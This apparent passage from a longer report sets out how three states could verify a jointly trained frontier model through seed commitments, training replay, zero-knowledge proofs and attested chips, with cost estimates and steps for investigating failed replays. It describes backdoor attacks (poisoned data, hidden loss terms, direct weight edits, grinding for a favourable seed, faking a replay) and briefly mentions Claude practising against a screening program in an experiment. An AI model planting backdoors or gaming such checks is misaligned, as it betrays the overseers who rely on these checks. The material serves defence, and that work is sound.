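If one engineer picks the seed, the partners have to trust that engineer not to have tried a million others first. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies: the checker supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that it drew them properly, or several parties draw them together. Drawing them together suits a joint project. For three states, it could work like this:

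1. They commit to the data, code and settings.
2. Each state picks a long random number in secret and publishes its hash.
3. Once all three hashes are public, each state reveals its number, and the others check it against the hash.
4. They combine the three numbers with XOR to make the seed, and every random number in the run comes from that seed.

For example, the four-bit numbers 0110, 0011 and 1001 combine to give the seed 1100. If at least one state picked its number at random and kept it secret, the seed is random too, because the other two had to commit to theirs without knowing that number.

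The data has to be fixed before the engineer learns the seed. Otherwise, the engineer could choose documents to suit the starting weights or the positions where those documents would appear.

A dishonest state could still try to influence the seed by revealing its number last. It could calculate the seed before anyone else, then claim to have lost its number in order to force a new draw. Each failure to reveal a number gives that state another try, so the partners should treat it as a serious breach. They should not draw a new seed after a crash either, or the engineer could keep crashing the run until a convenient seed came up. A fixed formula can derive the seeds for restarts and later stages from the original seed.

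Choi and colleagues propose an alternative for a single developer with no partners to draw with. The developer hashes every document $d_1, \dots, d_n$, adds a number $k$ of its own choice and hashes the result:

$$\text{seed} = H\big(H(d_1), H(d_2), \dots, H(d_n), k\big)$$

Changing one character in one document gives a different seed, and so unrelated starting weights and an unrelated data order. The developer therefore can't tune its data to a seed it already knows. However, because $k$ has 32 bits, the developer can still choose among about 4.3 billion seeds, and it could get more by making trivial edits to the data. A joint draw prevents the developer from choosing the seed.

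If new data arrives during the run, as it did for Marin, the developer can calculate a new seed from each new data set. Choi and colleagues say their method does not work for reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist in advance. A jointly drawn seed can still determine the random choices in that stage.

### Code that the reviewers approved

A malicious training program can plant a backdoor even when the training data is clean, for example by adding a hidden second goal to the loss. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) describes several earlier attacks of this kind. Reproducible builds would ensure that all three states compile the same program, but if their reviewers miss the extra goal, every replay will include it.

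Reviewers sometimes miss sabotage. According to a research digest, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026), the best AI auditor in a test on 11 sabotaged research projects scored 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. This means that, given one sabotaged and one clean project, the auditor would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious about 77% of the time. People working with AI help did slightly worse. Newer models may do better, but the partners should not rely only on reading the code.

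For a stronger check, one state could write its own training program from a plain description of the method, without looking at the original code. If the new program adds numbers in the same order and uses the same seed, its weights should match those of the original run bit for bit over a few segments. A hidden goal in the original program would cause a mismatch if it was active in those segments. The engineer could make it active only late in the run or only on certain batches, so the state should choose the segments at random after the run. The check would also miss malicious code in a library that both programs use.

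This would take a lot of work but far less computing than a second full run. It would also show whether the written description is complete. The description would then be the weak point, but it is much shorter than the code and easier for people from all three states to read closely.

### Weights swapped after the last check

The partners might replay the run perfectly, approve the weights and then install a different file. An attacker with the finished model can add a backdoor without training it again. Hong and colleagues did this to image classifiers by editing the weights directly, without the original training data. Their triggers worked at least 96% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 3%. They also designed the edits to survive later fine-tuning.

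Each state should therefore repeat the hash check on its own machines every time it loads the model, not just once on delivery. The check takes very little computing.

The check is harder when the installed file differs from the approved weights for a legitimate reason. Developers often convert a model to a smaller number format so that it runs faster, which changes every hash. The partners then need to repeat the conversion themselves, starting from the weights they approved, as they do when the architecture changes during the run. Post-training also changes the weights, so its record has to start from the exact base model that the replay confirmed.

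A state that uses the model over a network, on another state's machines, cannot hash the weights. It would have to accept the host's word about which weights are running, or insist on having its own copy.

### Inspecting the inputs after a match

Even if someone has tampered with the inputs, a full match makes them easier to investigate, because the partners know the files they are searching produced these weights. The commitments also stop anyone from replacing those files with cleaner versions later.

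The partners can run new screening programs on the same files for as long as they use the model. This helps because an engineer who plans to tamper can practise against today's screening program, as Claude did in the Anthropic experiment, but not against one written next year. If the partners ever discover a trigger, they can search the data for it, find out who supplied the documents that contain it, and train small models with and without those documents to see whether they cause the behaviour.

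Inspectors can also test the finished model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and had it investigated by four teams, whose techniques included analysing the training data. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to hide their behaviour, though, so the result is little evidence that such an audit would find a backdoor.

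The earlier probabilities show how much the replay and the search depend on each other. The partners initially put the chance that something was wrong at 10%. Suppose a search has a 60% chance of finding a problem in the inputs if there is one, and it finds nothing. Without a replay, the search would reduce the 10% only to 7.2%, because it cannot detect an altered computation. A matching replay without a search would reduce it to 5.3%. Together they would reduce it to about 2.2%, nearly all of which is the chance that the search missed a problem in the inputs.

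## What would this cost at frontier scale, and is there a cheaper proof?

For a recent frontier model, replaying the whole run on the same type of chip would cost slightly more than the original training. Replaying 1% of it would add about 13% to the original cost. Two alternatives, zero-knowledge proofs and attested hardware, could protect more of a developer's secrets, but neither is ready for a frontier run. Proving one training step would also probably cost more than repeating it.

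### A price for one run

If a training run would normally cost $C$, checking it by replay adds

$$\text{extra cost} = d\,C + f\,s\,(1+d)\,C + S + L$$

Here $d$ is the slowdown from making the original run repeatable, $f$ is the fraction of the run that the second party replays, and $s$ is the price ratio between the second party's machines and the original ones for the same work. $S$ is storage and $L$ is staff.

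Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is a suitable example. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s and cost $490 million, at about $2 per chip-hour. The estimate is rough because xAI's public statements are vague. Epoch AI also estimates that the run took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. To do that many in 246 million chip-hours, the H100s would have had to run at 57% of their peak 16-bit speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% for pretraining on a similar chip. At 35%, the same arithmetic would cost about $800 million.

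The other figures in the cost model are assumptions:

- **Length:** the run lasted 100 days, which means about 102,500 H100s.
- **Repeatable training on one type of chip:** 5% slower. This lies between the 2% listed for NVIDIA's library and the 8.2% that Peigné - Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, measured at worst on a 7-billion-parameter model.
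- **Matching another maker's chips:** 36% slower with exact sums, the middle of CertiSum's range, or 5.2 times as long with RepOps.
- **Price of the second party's chips:** the same for the same work, so $s = 1$.
- **Storage:** one copy of 1,000 checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model for a year. The 14 petabytes cost about $620 per terabyte, the price implied by Peigné - Lefebvre and colleagues' storage budget.
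- **Staff:** 50 people for a year at $500,000 each.
- **Post-training:** as easy to replay as pretraining, which is optimistic.

| Case | Slower original run | Replay | Storage | Staff | Total | Share of the original cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay, same type of chip | 25 | 515 | 9 | 25 | 574 | 117% |
| 1% replayed, same type of chip | 25 | 5 | 9 | 25 | 64 | 13% |
| Full replay, another maker's chips, exact sums | 176 | 666 | 9 | 25 | 876 | 179% |
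| Full replay, another maker's chips, RepOps | 2,058 | 2,548 | 9 | 25 | 4,640 | 947% |

*Millions of dollars*

Sampling makes the replay cheap, but exact sums still slow the whole original run. If the partners trained this way and then replayed only 1% of the run on another maker's chips, they would still pay about $217 million, most of it for the slower training.

A 1% sample also gives limited protection, since it would include a single altered segment only 1% of the time. Replaying each further percentage point of the run costs about $5 million.

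The staff figure is the least certain. In a 2024 study of models such as GPT-4, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of development costs. A replay team should be much smaller because it doesn't have to invent the model, but it would need engineers who can write repeatable kernels, and they are in high demand among developers.

Frontier runs have grown since Grok 4. OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026), a short report on a Chinese business site. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If that trend continued from Grok 4, a leading run in December 2026 would cost about $2.9 billion, and a full replay would cost about another $3 billion.

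Leading developers could afford the smaller checks. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The $64 million for a sampled replay is less than 1% of that, and the $574 million for a full replay is about 6%.

### Old chips, scarce chips and delay

Waiting makes a replay cheaper if the second party can use new chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the $515 million replay would cost about $345 million after one year and $155 million after three. But newer chips may round differently, so partners who used ordinary arithmetic would need to keep some of the old ones. Reserving 1,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $17.5 million, enough to replay about 3.4% of the run.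 Reserving the whole cluster for a year would cost $1.8 billion, more than three times the price of an immediate replay.

Better algorithms don't make a replay much cheaper either. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year. Much of that decline comes from finding cheaper ways to get answers of the same quality, but a replay must repeat the original calculation even if a more efficient method now exists.

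Very old runs become easy to repeat as data centres grow. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that in late 2025 one data centre could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. Repeating an old run could help investigators who find a backdoor years later, but it would come too late to protect the governments that had been using the model.

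If the partners refuse to use the model until a full replay has finished, the delay may matter more than the second party's costs. A replay that started after training would take 105 days on a cluster as large as the original. Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so rivals' largest runs would grow by about 60% in that time. The delay could get longer, since Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

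The second party can avoid most of this delay by starting while the original run is still going. It would finish a few hours after the last checkpoint arrived, but the partners would need two large clusters at once. Unlike the original training, a replay can also run many segments at once, because each starts from a saved checkpoint. With ten times as many chips, the replay would take about ten days. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s and could do the work in about a week, if its chips reproduced the original results bit for bit and, probably harder to arrange, its owner were willing to stop everything else.

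Faulty hardware could add a cost that isn't in the table. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of silent data corruption of about one event per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run as long as Grok 4's would then have about 2,500 to 25,000 such errors. Even at the lower figure, more than nine in ten of its 1,000 segments would contain at least one, and most untampered segments might fail an exact replay. Investigating these false alarms could cost more than the replay unless the partners caught the errors during training and redid the affected steps, or hashed every step so that they could find each mismatch quickly.

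### Experiments and discarded runs

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. If the partners had to replay all the research computing, it would cost roughly four to ten times as much as replaying only the final runs.

The partners can skip most of the team's experiments when they repeat the training run. For example, an experiment that helped the team choose a learning rate did not put any weights or data into the finished model, and the partners can judge the learning rate for themselves. An insider could fake an experiment to make a bad setting look good, but the partners could repeat that experiment if the choice looked odd.

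The exceptions are runs whose products were used to make the final model, such as a model that wrote training data, a specialist that the final model learned to imitate, a reward model or a classifier that filtered documents. The partners should either check how these models were made or treat their output as untrusted data and examine it directly. They need to replay an abandoned branch of the main run only if the reason for abandoning it is in doubt.

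### Proving a calculation without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof is a short file that lets someone check that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the private numbers in it. A developer could use one to prove that it had trained a model on data with a certain hash, while keeping the data and the weights secret.

To make such a proof, software turns the calculation into a long list of equations that all hold only if every step is right. It then combines them so that a false equation would almost certainly fail a random test. A simpler test, Freivalds' algorithm, hides nothing but shows how checking can take less work than repeating. Suppose a developer claims that $AB = C$:

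$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&12\end{pmatrix}$$

The checker picks a random list of numbers, say $r = (1, 2)$, and computes $A(Br)$ and $Cr$. Both equal $(16, 34)$, as they should. If the developer had changed the 12 to 13, $Cr$ would be $(16, 36)$. For square matrices with 16,384 rows, like some in a large language model, the check takes about one five-thousandth of the work of multiplying the matrices.

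The shortcut is unreliable in floating-point arithmetic because computing $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ involves adding numbers in different orders, so rounding can make the results differ even when the chip did everything right. Existing proof systems therefore convert the model to whole-number arithmetic and prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. Training with 8-bit whole numbers would avoid the problem, and OPEN-1B used them for most of its matrix multiplication, though with some loss of quality.

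The largest demonstrations are far smaller than a frontier run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe VeriLoRA, which took about 250 seconds to prove a single step of LoRA fine-tuning on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Proving 10,000 steps at that speed would take about a month, and LoRA trains only a small add-on to the model. An earlier system, zkDL, covered full training, but only for image models with tens of millions of parameters. Baker and colleagues' RAND paper estimated that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. At that rate, Grok 4 would cost $245 trillion.

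### The 2026 plan for frontier training

In June 2026 Peigné - Lefebvre and colleagues argued that a different design could cut this to something affordable. The developer would not prove the whole run but would have to be ready to prove any part of it:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, the data and the starting weights.
2. At every step, it hashes six sets of intermediate results in each layer. Devices that the auditor controls hash the traffic between machines, so the developer cannot invent a run that never happened.
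3. The auditor picks a step and some random positions in its results.
4. The developer repeats that step on its own GPUs and produces a proof that the numbers at those positions follow from the committed ones. The proof covers the chip's own floating-point arithmetic, and the auditor never sees the numbers.

The estimates are for a run the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and a $100 million budget. Training would cost 2 to 10% more, mainly because it has to be deterministic. A full proof of one step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000. A programme of ten such proofs and 10,600 smaller ones would cost about $326,000. Only the estimate of the slowdown from determinism is based on measurements of training, and those used a much smaller model on eight GPUs.

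Proofs of this kind would cost more than replay. In a $100 million run of 100,000 steps, repeating one step would cost $1,000, and proving it would cost about 14 times as much. Proving every step would cost $1.4 billion, and the programme looks cheap because it covers only a small part of the run.

With this proof, the auditor also checks only a sample of the numbers within each step. Checking 4,605 random positions in each set of results would almost certainly reveal a change that affected 1% of them. But a set can contain 33 million numbers, and an engineer who altered a single number would have about a 0.014% chance of being caught when the auditor checked that set. An exact replay of the step would always catch the change.

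The plan is better suited to catching a developer who secretly trains beyond a legal limit on computing. If the developer used ten times as much data as it declared, two random checks of the training inputs would have a 99% chance of exposing it. The same method would need about 184 million checks to have the same chance of catching an engineer who slipped 250 extra documents into a run with 10 billion.

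Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype is about three years away and list 13 unsolved problems. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of a full training step in ordinary floating point, even for a language model with a million parameters, and they say that failing to produce one would force a redesign. Their cost estimate also assumes that the chip adds one product at a time and rounds to the nearest number. Khattak and Mikaitis found that NVIDIA's circuits instead add several products at once and cut off the extra digits. Each type of chip would therefore need its own set of equations. The plan does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, which together make up much of what frontier developers now do.

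### Chips that sign for what they ran

Attested hardware relies on a secret key inside the chip. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hashes with this key. The maker publishes a certificate for the key, so a partner in another country can check that a genuine chip signed the hashes. The chip also keeps its working memory separate from the rest of the computer to stop the operator from reading or changing the data once the approved program is running.

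Signed statements from every chip in the cluster could close a gap left by sampled replay, because they would give the partners some evidence about all the segments, including those that nobody replayed. They would also need much less computing than a zero-knowledge proof. However, a signed statement normally shows which program a chip loaded, and does not prove that every later calculation was right, so a chip with a faulty circuit can sign a true statement and still produce wrong results.

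The isolation has weaknesses too. Su and colleagues cite recent work showing that AI programs on trusted hardware can still be vulnerable to attacks through flaws in the chip's internal design or through the host computer. This is especially worrying in a joint project, because the state that runs the data centre has the machines for months. If its engineers extracted a signing key, they could produce false statements that looked genuine.

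Even a chip that nobody can break requires trust in its maker. Only a few companies make suitable chips, and a project that trains on NVIDIA hardware would depend on NVIDIA's design, keys and certificates. A partner might worry that the maker's home government could force the maker to help it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that purpose-built chips for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators, and that an open design several countries could inspect would take longer. They also say that NVIDIA's existing system lacks the interface and speed to hash all the traffic between GPUs inside a machine.

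### Which check suits which project

| | Replay | Zero-knowledge proof | Attested hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 13% extra for a 1% sample, 117% for everything | An estimated 2–10% extra for a very small sample, with each proven step costing about 14 times the original | Little extra computing, but purpose-built chips would need years of development |
| Secrecy | The second party sees the data, code and checkpoints | The auditor sees hashes, proofs and a few public facts about the run | Outsiders can see only hashes |
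| Readiness | Possible now on matching chips, though untested by outsiders at frontier scale | Perhaps three years from a prototype | Partly available, with known weaknesses |
| Whom to trust | The second party and its machines, and the shared chip design | The proof software and the devices watching the network | The chip's maker, and everyone with access to the machines |

The three states already intend to share the model, so they gain little by hiding its weights from one another. Replay is their best choice, with signed statements from the chips as additional evidence for the segments they don't replay. A zero-knowledge proof makes more sense between rivals, for example if a company had to satisfy a foreign inspector without handing over its model.

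None of these methods would catch the engineer who poisoned the data before the partners hashed it. A replay would reproduce the backdoor, a proof would confirm that the developer had trained on exactly those documents, and a chip would sign the hash of the poisoned file. Secrecy makes this worse, because a partner who sees only the hash of a data set cannot search the data for poison.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, in which the developer uses a random sample to prove that a public screening program flags less than a certain share of the documents. This might work for a rule such as a limit on the amount of biological data. It would be close to useless for detecting a few hundred documents in 10 billion, even if the screening program could recognise them.

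## Who would run the replay in a joint project, and what follows if it fails?

Once the three states have agreed to use replay, they have to decide whose machines will run it. Each state could replay segments in its own data centre, all three could guard one facility together, or they could appoint an outside body to run the replay. Using their own data centres is the simplest choice for partners who already plan to share the model. They also need a plan for failed replays. Most failures will probably have innocent causes, and even proof that someone altered the run may not show who did it.

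| Who runs the replay | Who sees the weights and data | Whose hardware the partners must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Each state, in its own data centre | Every state that replays | Each relies on its own machines and on the chips' maker |
| One facility that all three guard | The facility's operators, under supervision | The facility's machines, unless several sets of machines check one another |
| An outside body | The outside body's staff | The outside body's machines and suppliers |

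If each state runs the replay in its own data centre, no state has to trust another's machines. But each then needs copies of the checkpoints and data, which gives thieves more places to steal them from. A state that contributed medical records or intelligence files may also refuse to send them abroad.

A shared facility could ease both problems. Baker and colleagues describe one version, which they call a trusted cluster. The party doing the checking supplies, guards and operates the computers. The party being checked controls what leaves the building, which includes supervising the operators and making sure they don't carry out storage devices. In the three-state project, the state whose files are in use could control what leaves.

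An outside body would need frontier-scale computing and engineers who can repeat a frontier run. Every partner would also have to trust it, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's short brief *Verification of Frontier AI* acknowledges that a third party everyone trusts can be hard to find.

### Why a suspect's own replay proves little

If the partners suspect the state that runs the original data centre, a match is stronger evidence when one of them replays the segment on machines the state does not control. That partner has no reason to fake a match. If the state runs the replay itself and reports a match, the original run may have been honest, but the state's machines may also have repeated the tampering or copied the expected answer from the saved checkpoint.

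In the earlier example, a match on a partner's machines lowered the chance of an altered computation from 5% to about 0.05%. If an altered run would match 90% of the time on the operator's own machines, a match there would lower the chance only to 4.6%.

A mismatch is more convincing when the operator reports it, because an operator is unlikely to invent evidence against itself. An accuser could invent a mismatch, so a third state should repeat any replay that fails on the accuser's machines.

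All three states send engineers to the data centre, so someone other than the operator could have altered the run. If that person works for the state doing the replay, the state might report a false match to protect them. Having two states replay each chosen segment would make this harder, but for a run the size of Grok 4 it would add about $5 million to the cost of a 1% sample.

The partners can also hide the expected answer from the machines that run the replay. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes keeping the answer on a small, simple computer that sends only the inputs to the powerful replay machines. For training, those machines would get the checkpoint from the start of a segment but not the one from the end, so a compromised machine couldn't pass the check by copying the answer.

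If both sides use the same type of chip, replaying the run on the accuser's machines still leaves the risk of a backdoor in the chip's design. Baker and colleagues suggest surrounding the suspect chips with processors and network equipment from suppliers that the checker trusts. The checker could also imitate the chips in software, but an expert they interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times, so this would work only for tiny samples.

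### Designs written for rivals

Most research on who should run such checks addresses a different problem, how rival states can verify each other's claims about what their data centres compute. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe partial re-running, in which the operator keeps a full transcript of its training, and a data centre that both sides trust repeats short parts and reports only whether they match. Scher and Thiergart estimated that the record-keeping could be ready within a year, but that the re-running would take one to five years to develop and the trusted data centre one to six. Much of the difficulty lies in protecting each state's code and weights, which could be as sensitive as the locations of its nuclear weapons.

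Baker and colleagues add constraints, because a false record can sometimes pass a replay. For example, a dishonest operator could hide finished weights in the training data and submit a program that simply copies them over the old ones. To prevent this, the checker can require separate functions for the loss, the gradient and the update, and allow the weights to change only according to

$$w_{i+1} = w_i + u(g_1, \dots, g_i)$$

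where $g_1, \dots, g_i$ are the gradients so far and $u$ is a simple rule, perhaps less than 10,000 characters long. The checker runs each function separately, with access only to the inputs it needs, and can replace the gradient code with its own. Partners looking for an insider could use the same rule. A line that overwrites weights would then have no place in the update code, so reviewers could concentrate on the code that calculates the loss.

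In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and secure together. Either security features in the chips or devices on the network would produce commitments to the original computation, and the centre would check the revealed data against them. They think states could verify rules about data-centre computing this way within a few years. They consider agreements to pool AI resources verifiable already, because shared institutions normally give members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the resources. But that information would not expose an engineer who had secretly changed some weights.

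*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for the network devices. The device hashes the data that enters or leaves a data centre and sends only the hashes to the checker. A glass splitter copies this outgoing signal to the operator, who can confirm that it contains nothing else. The design leaves the replay to a separate facility.

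Cankaya's paper describes such a facility. It would hold at least three small clusters, including one trusted by the operator, one by the checker and one by a third party, with different suppliers and software. Each cluster would repeat the sampled work, and no result would leave the building unless their results agreed.

Partners looking for an insider can reuse the early commitments, the random choice of segments, the hidden answer and the comparison between independently supplied machines from these designs. Network taps would help less, because a tap at the edge of the data centre would miss an edit made from inside. It would still hash remote logins and files loaded from outside, and the engineer could not later remove those hashes from the partners' copies.

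Other parts matter less, because the three states do not need to search for hidden data centres and can start replaying without waiting for technology that conceals the model from the checker. Cankaya assumes that a whole government and all its companies are working together to cheat, whereas the operator in a joint project may be as keen as anyone to catch the engineer. But Baker and colleagues also rely on interviews and whistleblowers, which work best against large conspiracies, and an engineer acting alone has no accomplice who might talk.

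### Should replay be a standing duty?

The partners could order a replay only when they suspect tampering, or they could make it a routine part of every run. If replays were routine, no state would have to accuse another to get one. The partners would also learn how often honest segments fail, which they need to know to judge whether a failure is unusual.

Routine checks may deter tampering as well. Cankaya draws on a standard condition from cryptography, under which cheating does not pay if

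$$p \times L > G$$

where $p$ is the chance of getting caught, $L$ is the cost of getting caught and $G$ is the gain from cheating. If the partners replay 1% of the segments and the engineer alters one, $p$ is 1%, so the cost must be more than 100 times the gain. A prison sentence might deter an engineer acting alone. A government that wanted lasting access to its partners' systems might accept a 1% risk.

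One objection is that replay spreads sensitive files. Baker and colleagues suggest that data owners could store their own files and hand them over when asked. In a joint project, the partners could use the earlier commitments to detect any substituted files, then replay the relevant segments in the shared facility. Hidden signals could still leak information from the facility. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold such leaks below about a kilobit per second than to stop them entirely. That limit would protect weights much better than short secrets, because at that rate the two terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model would take about 500 years to leak, while a password would take less than a second.

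Replays also cause delay, which critics could object to, but running them during training removes most of it. Harack and colleagues note that an agreement can set separate times for the work, the commitment, the check and any penalty. The three states might require commitments at every checkpoint and replays within a week, and bar the model from sensitive work until the final replays match.

False assurance is harder to deal with. If the engineer poisoned the data before anyone hashed it, the engineer's government could cite a perfect match as a reason not to search the data. The partners could make the data search compulsory too. They could also publish every match with the number of segments replayed and the chance of having missed a single alteration, though busy officials may still remember only that the model passed.

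### Working through a failed match

A single failed replay is weak evidence of tampering. Suppose 2% of honest segments fail because of faulty chips and similar problems, while one segment in 10,000 contains tampering, which always causes a failure. The chance that a failed segment contains tampering is then about

$$\frac{0.0001}{0.0001 + 0.02} \approx 0.5\%$$

Now suppose investigators can explain 99% of the innocent failures and never mistake tampering for one of them. Among the failures that remain unexplained, the chance of tampering rises to about

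$$\frac{0.0001}{0.0001 + 0.0002} \approx 33\%$$

Most of the work therefore lies in ruling out innocent causes. It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests:

1. The operator stops deleting checkpoints and logs, and repairs no machine that took part in the segment unless a partner is present.
2. Another state repeats the replay on its own machines. If its result matches the original, the first replay was probably at fault. If the two replays agree with each other but not with the original, the partners turn to the original run and its record.
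3. The partners look for a software difference by comparing the hashes of the programs, libraries, drivers and settings, and by checking the parallel layout. They also replay a neighbouring segment, because a wrong library version will usually spoil that one too.
4. They look for an unlogged intervention, such as a restart or a skipped batch, by comparing the training record with the machines' own logs. They can also ask engineers privately whether the record fits what they remember, as Baker and colleagues suggest for inspections. To test a possible explanation, they add the missing change to the replay. If every bit then matches, they have very probably found the cause.
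5. They use the saved hashes, or a referee and bisection, to find the first step that differs. Within that step, they look for the first operation that differs, as OpGuard does, and test the chip that performed it for a hardware fault.

The last search may not trace the mismatch to a single operation. If a chip made one passing error, or somebody edited the weights once, repeating the step on the original machines will give the correct result. The partners can then rely only on the hashes saved during the original run to narrow the search. They could identify the step and the GPU from a record as detailed as OPEN-1B's, but only the segment if hashes were saved just at checkpoints.

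### What the first difference says about the culprit

| First difference | Likely explanation | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A chip repeats the same wrong answer | Faulty hardware | Whether somebody damaged or altered the chip |
| A chip gives a wrong answer once, then passes every test | A passing fault or interference | Which of the two it was |
| The batch differs from the recorded one | A data-loading bug or swapped data | Whether somebody meant to change it |
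| The weights match at the end of one step but differ at the start of the next | A memory fault or an edit from outside the training program | Who made the edit, if there was one |

The location and time of the first difference narrow down who could have caused it. If the weights changed on one machine between two steps, investigators can look up who was logged in and which other programs were running. But the person responsible may have used a colleague's password, or planted a program months earlier that ran when they weren't logged in. The partners therefore need other evidence to connect the account in a login record to a person.

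Intent is harder still to establish. A debugging command left in place by mistake can change the same weights as deliberate sabotage. Messages, code drafts and interviews don't always settle the question. In the ByteDance case, the two sides still disagreed two years later about most of what had happened.

If a copy of the weights from just after the alteration survives, the partners may learn more about what it did by repeating the step correctly and comparing the two versions. Both versions started from the same weights, so the methods for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version could work. A change that specifically made the model write insecure code would be hard to explain as a chip fault. A backdoor could still be present even if the partners found nothing.

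Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a procedure that always attributes a failure to either technical error or malice. This is probably too much to expect, because a chip that errs once and then passes every test leaves nothing more to examine. But the partners don't need to identify a culprit to make the model safe. They can remove the suspect machines and retrain from the last checkpoint they trust. For a run that costs $490 million over 100 days, repeating a week of training would cost about $34 million.

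### What to settle before the run

The partners should set the threshold for a failure before they have results to dispute. If the replay uses the same chips and software as the original run, a single different bit should trigger an investigation. For approximate replays, the partners need a tolerance based on honest trials. A missing file should count as an outright failure, as it does in Cankaya's design.

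They can also set a limit on the overall failure rate. If 2% of honest segments normally fail, six or more failures in 100 replays would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. A rate that high would justify checking the whole cluster. Even when the rate is low, they should not dismiss an unexplained failure, because one altered segment may be enough to insert a backdoor.

The referee should not be the operator, the state that reported the mismatch or the employer of anyone with access to the affected machines. In a project where all three states send engineers, there may be no partner that qualifies. An outside body could referee much more easily than it could run the replays, because a referee may need to repeat only one operation. Baker and colleagues also point to arms control, where permanent commissions of experts have helped parties resolve ambiguous findings.

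The partners should examine a suspect chip together. If one side tests it in private, the other may fear that the tester tampered with it, a concern Harack and colleagues raise about hardware checks in general.

The partners also need to agree in advance on *access to logs*. Each partner should receive hashes of the login, repair and scheduling logs as the machines write them, and the operator should have to produce the full text for any period under investigation. Otherwise, the operator might cite privacy or national security to withhold the logs during an investigation.

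The last decision is whether to stop training. Baker and colleagues list a precautionary pause as an emergency measure with a high economic cost. In the $490 million example, an idle day would cost $4.9 million. If the partners continue training and later find tampering, they lose the work done since the mismatch, but a pause would have wasted the same days. If the cause is innocent, they lose nothing by continuing.

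If every mismatch automatically stopped training, any state could halt the project by reporting a false mismatch. Training should therefore normally continue on the remaining machines while the partners replay more segments and avoid using any checkpoint saved after the mismatch. The partners should stop training if the interference seems to be continuing or if further training would destroy evidence.
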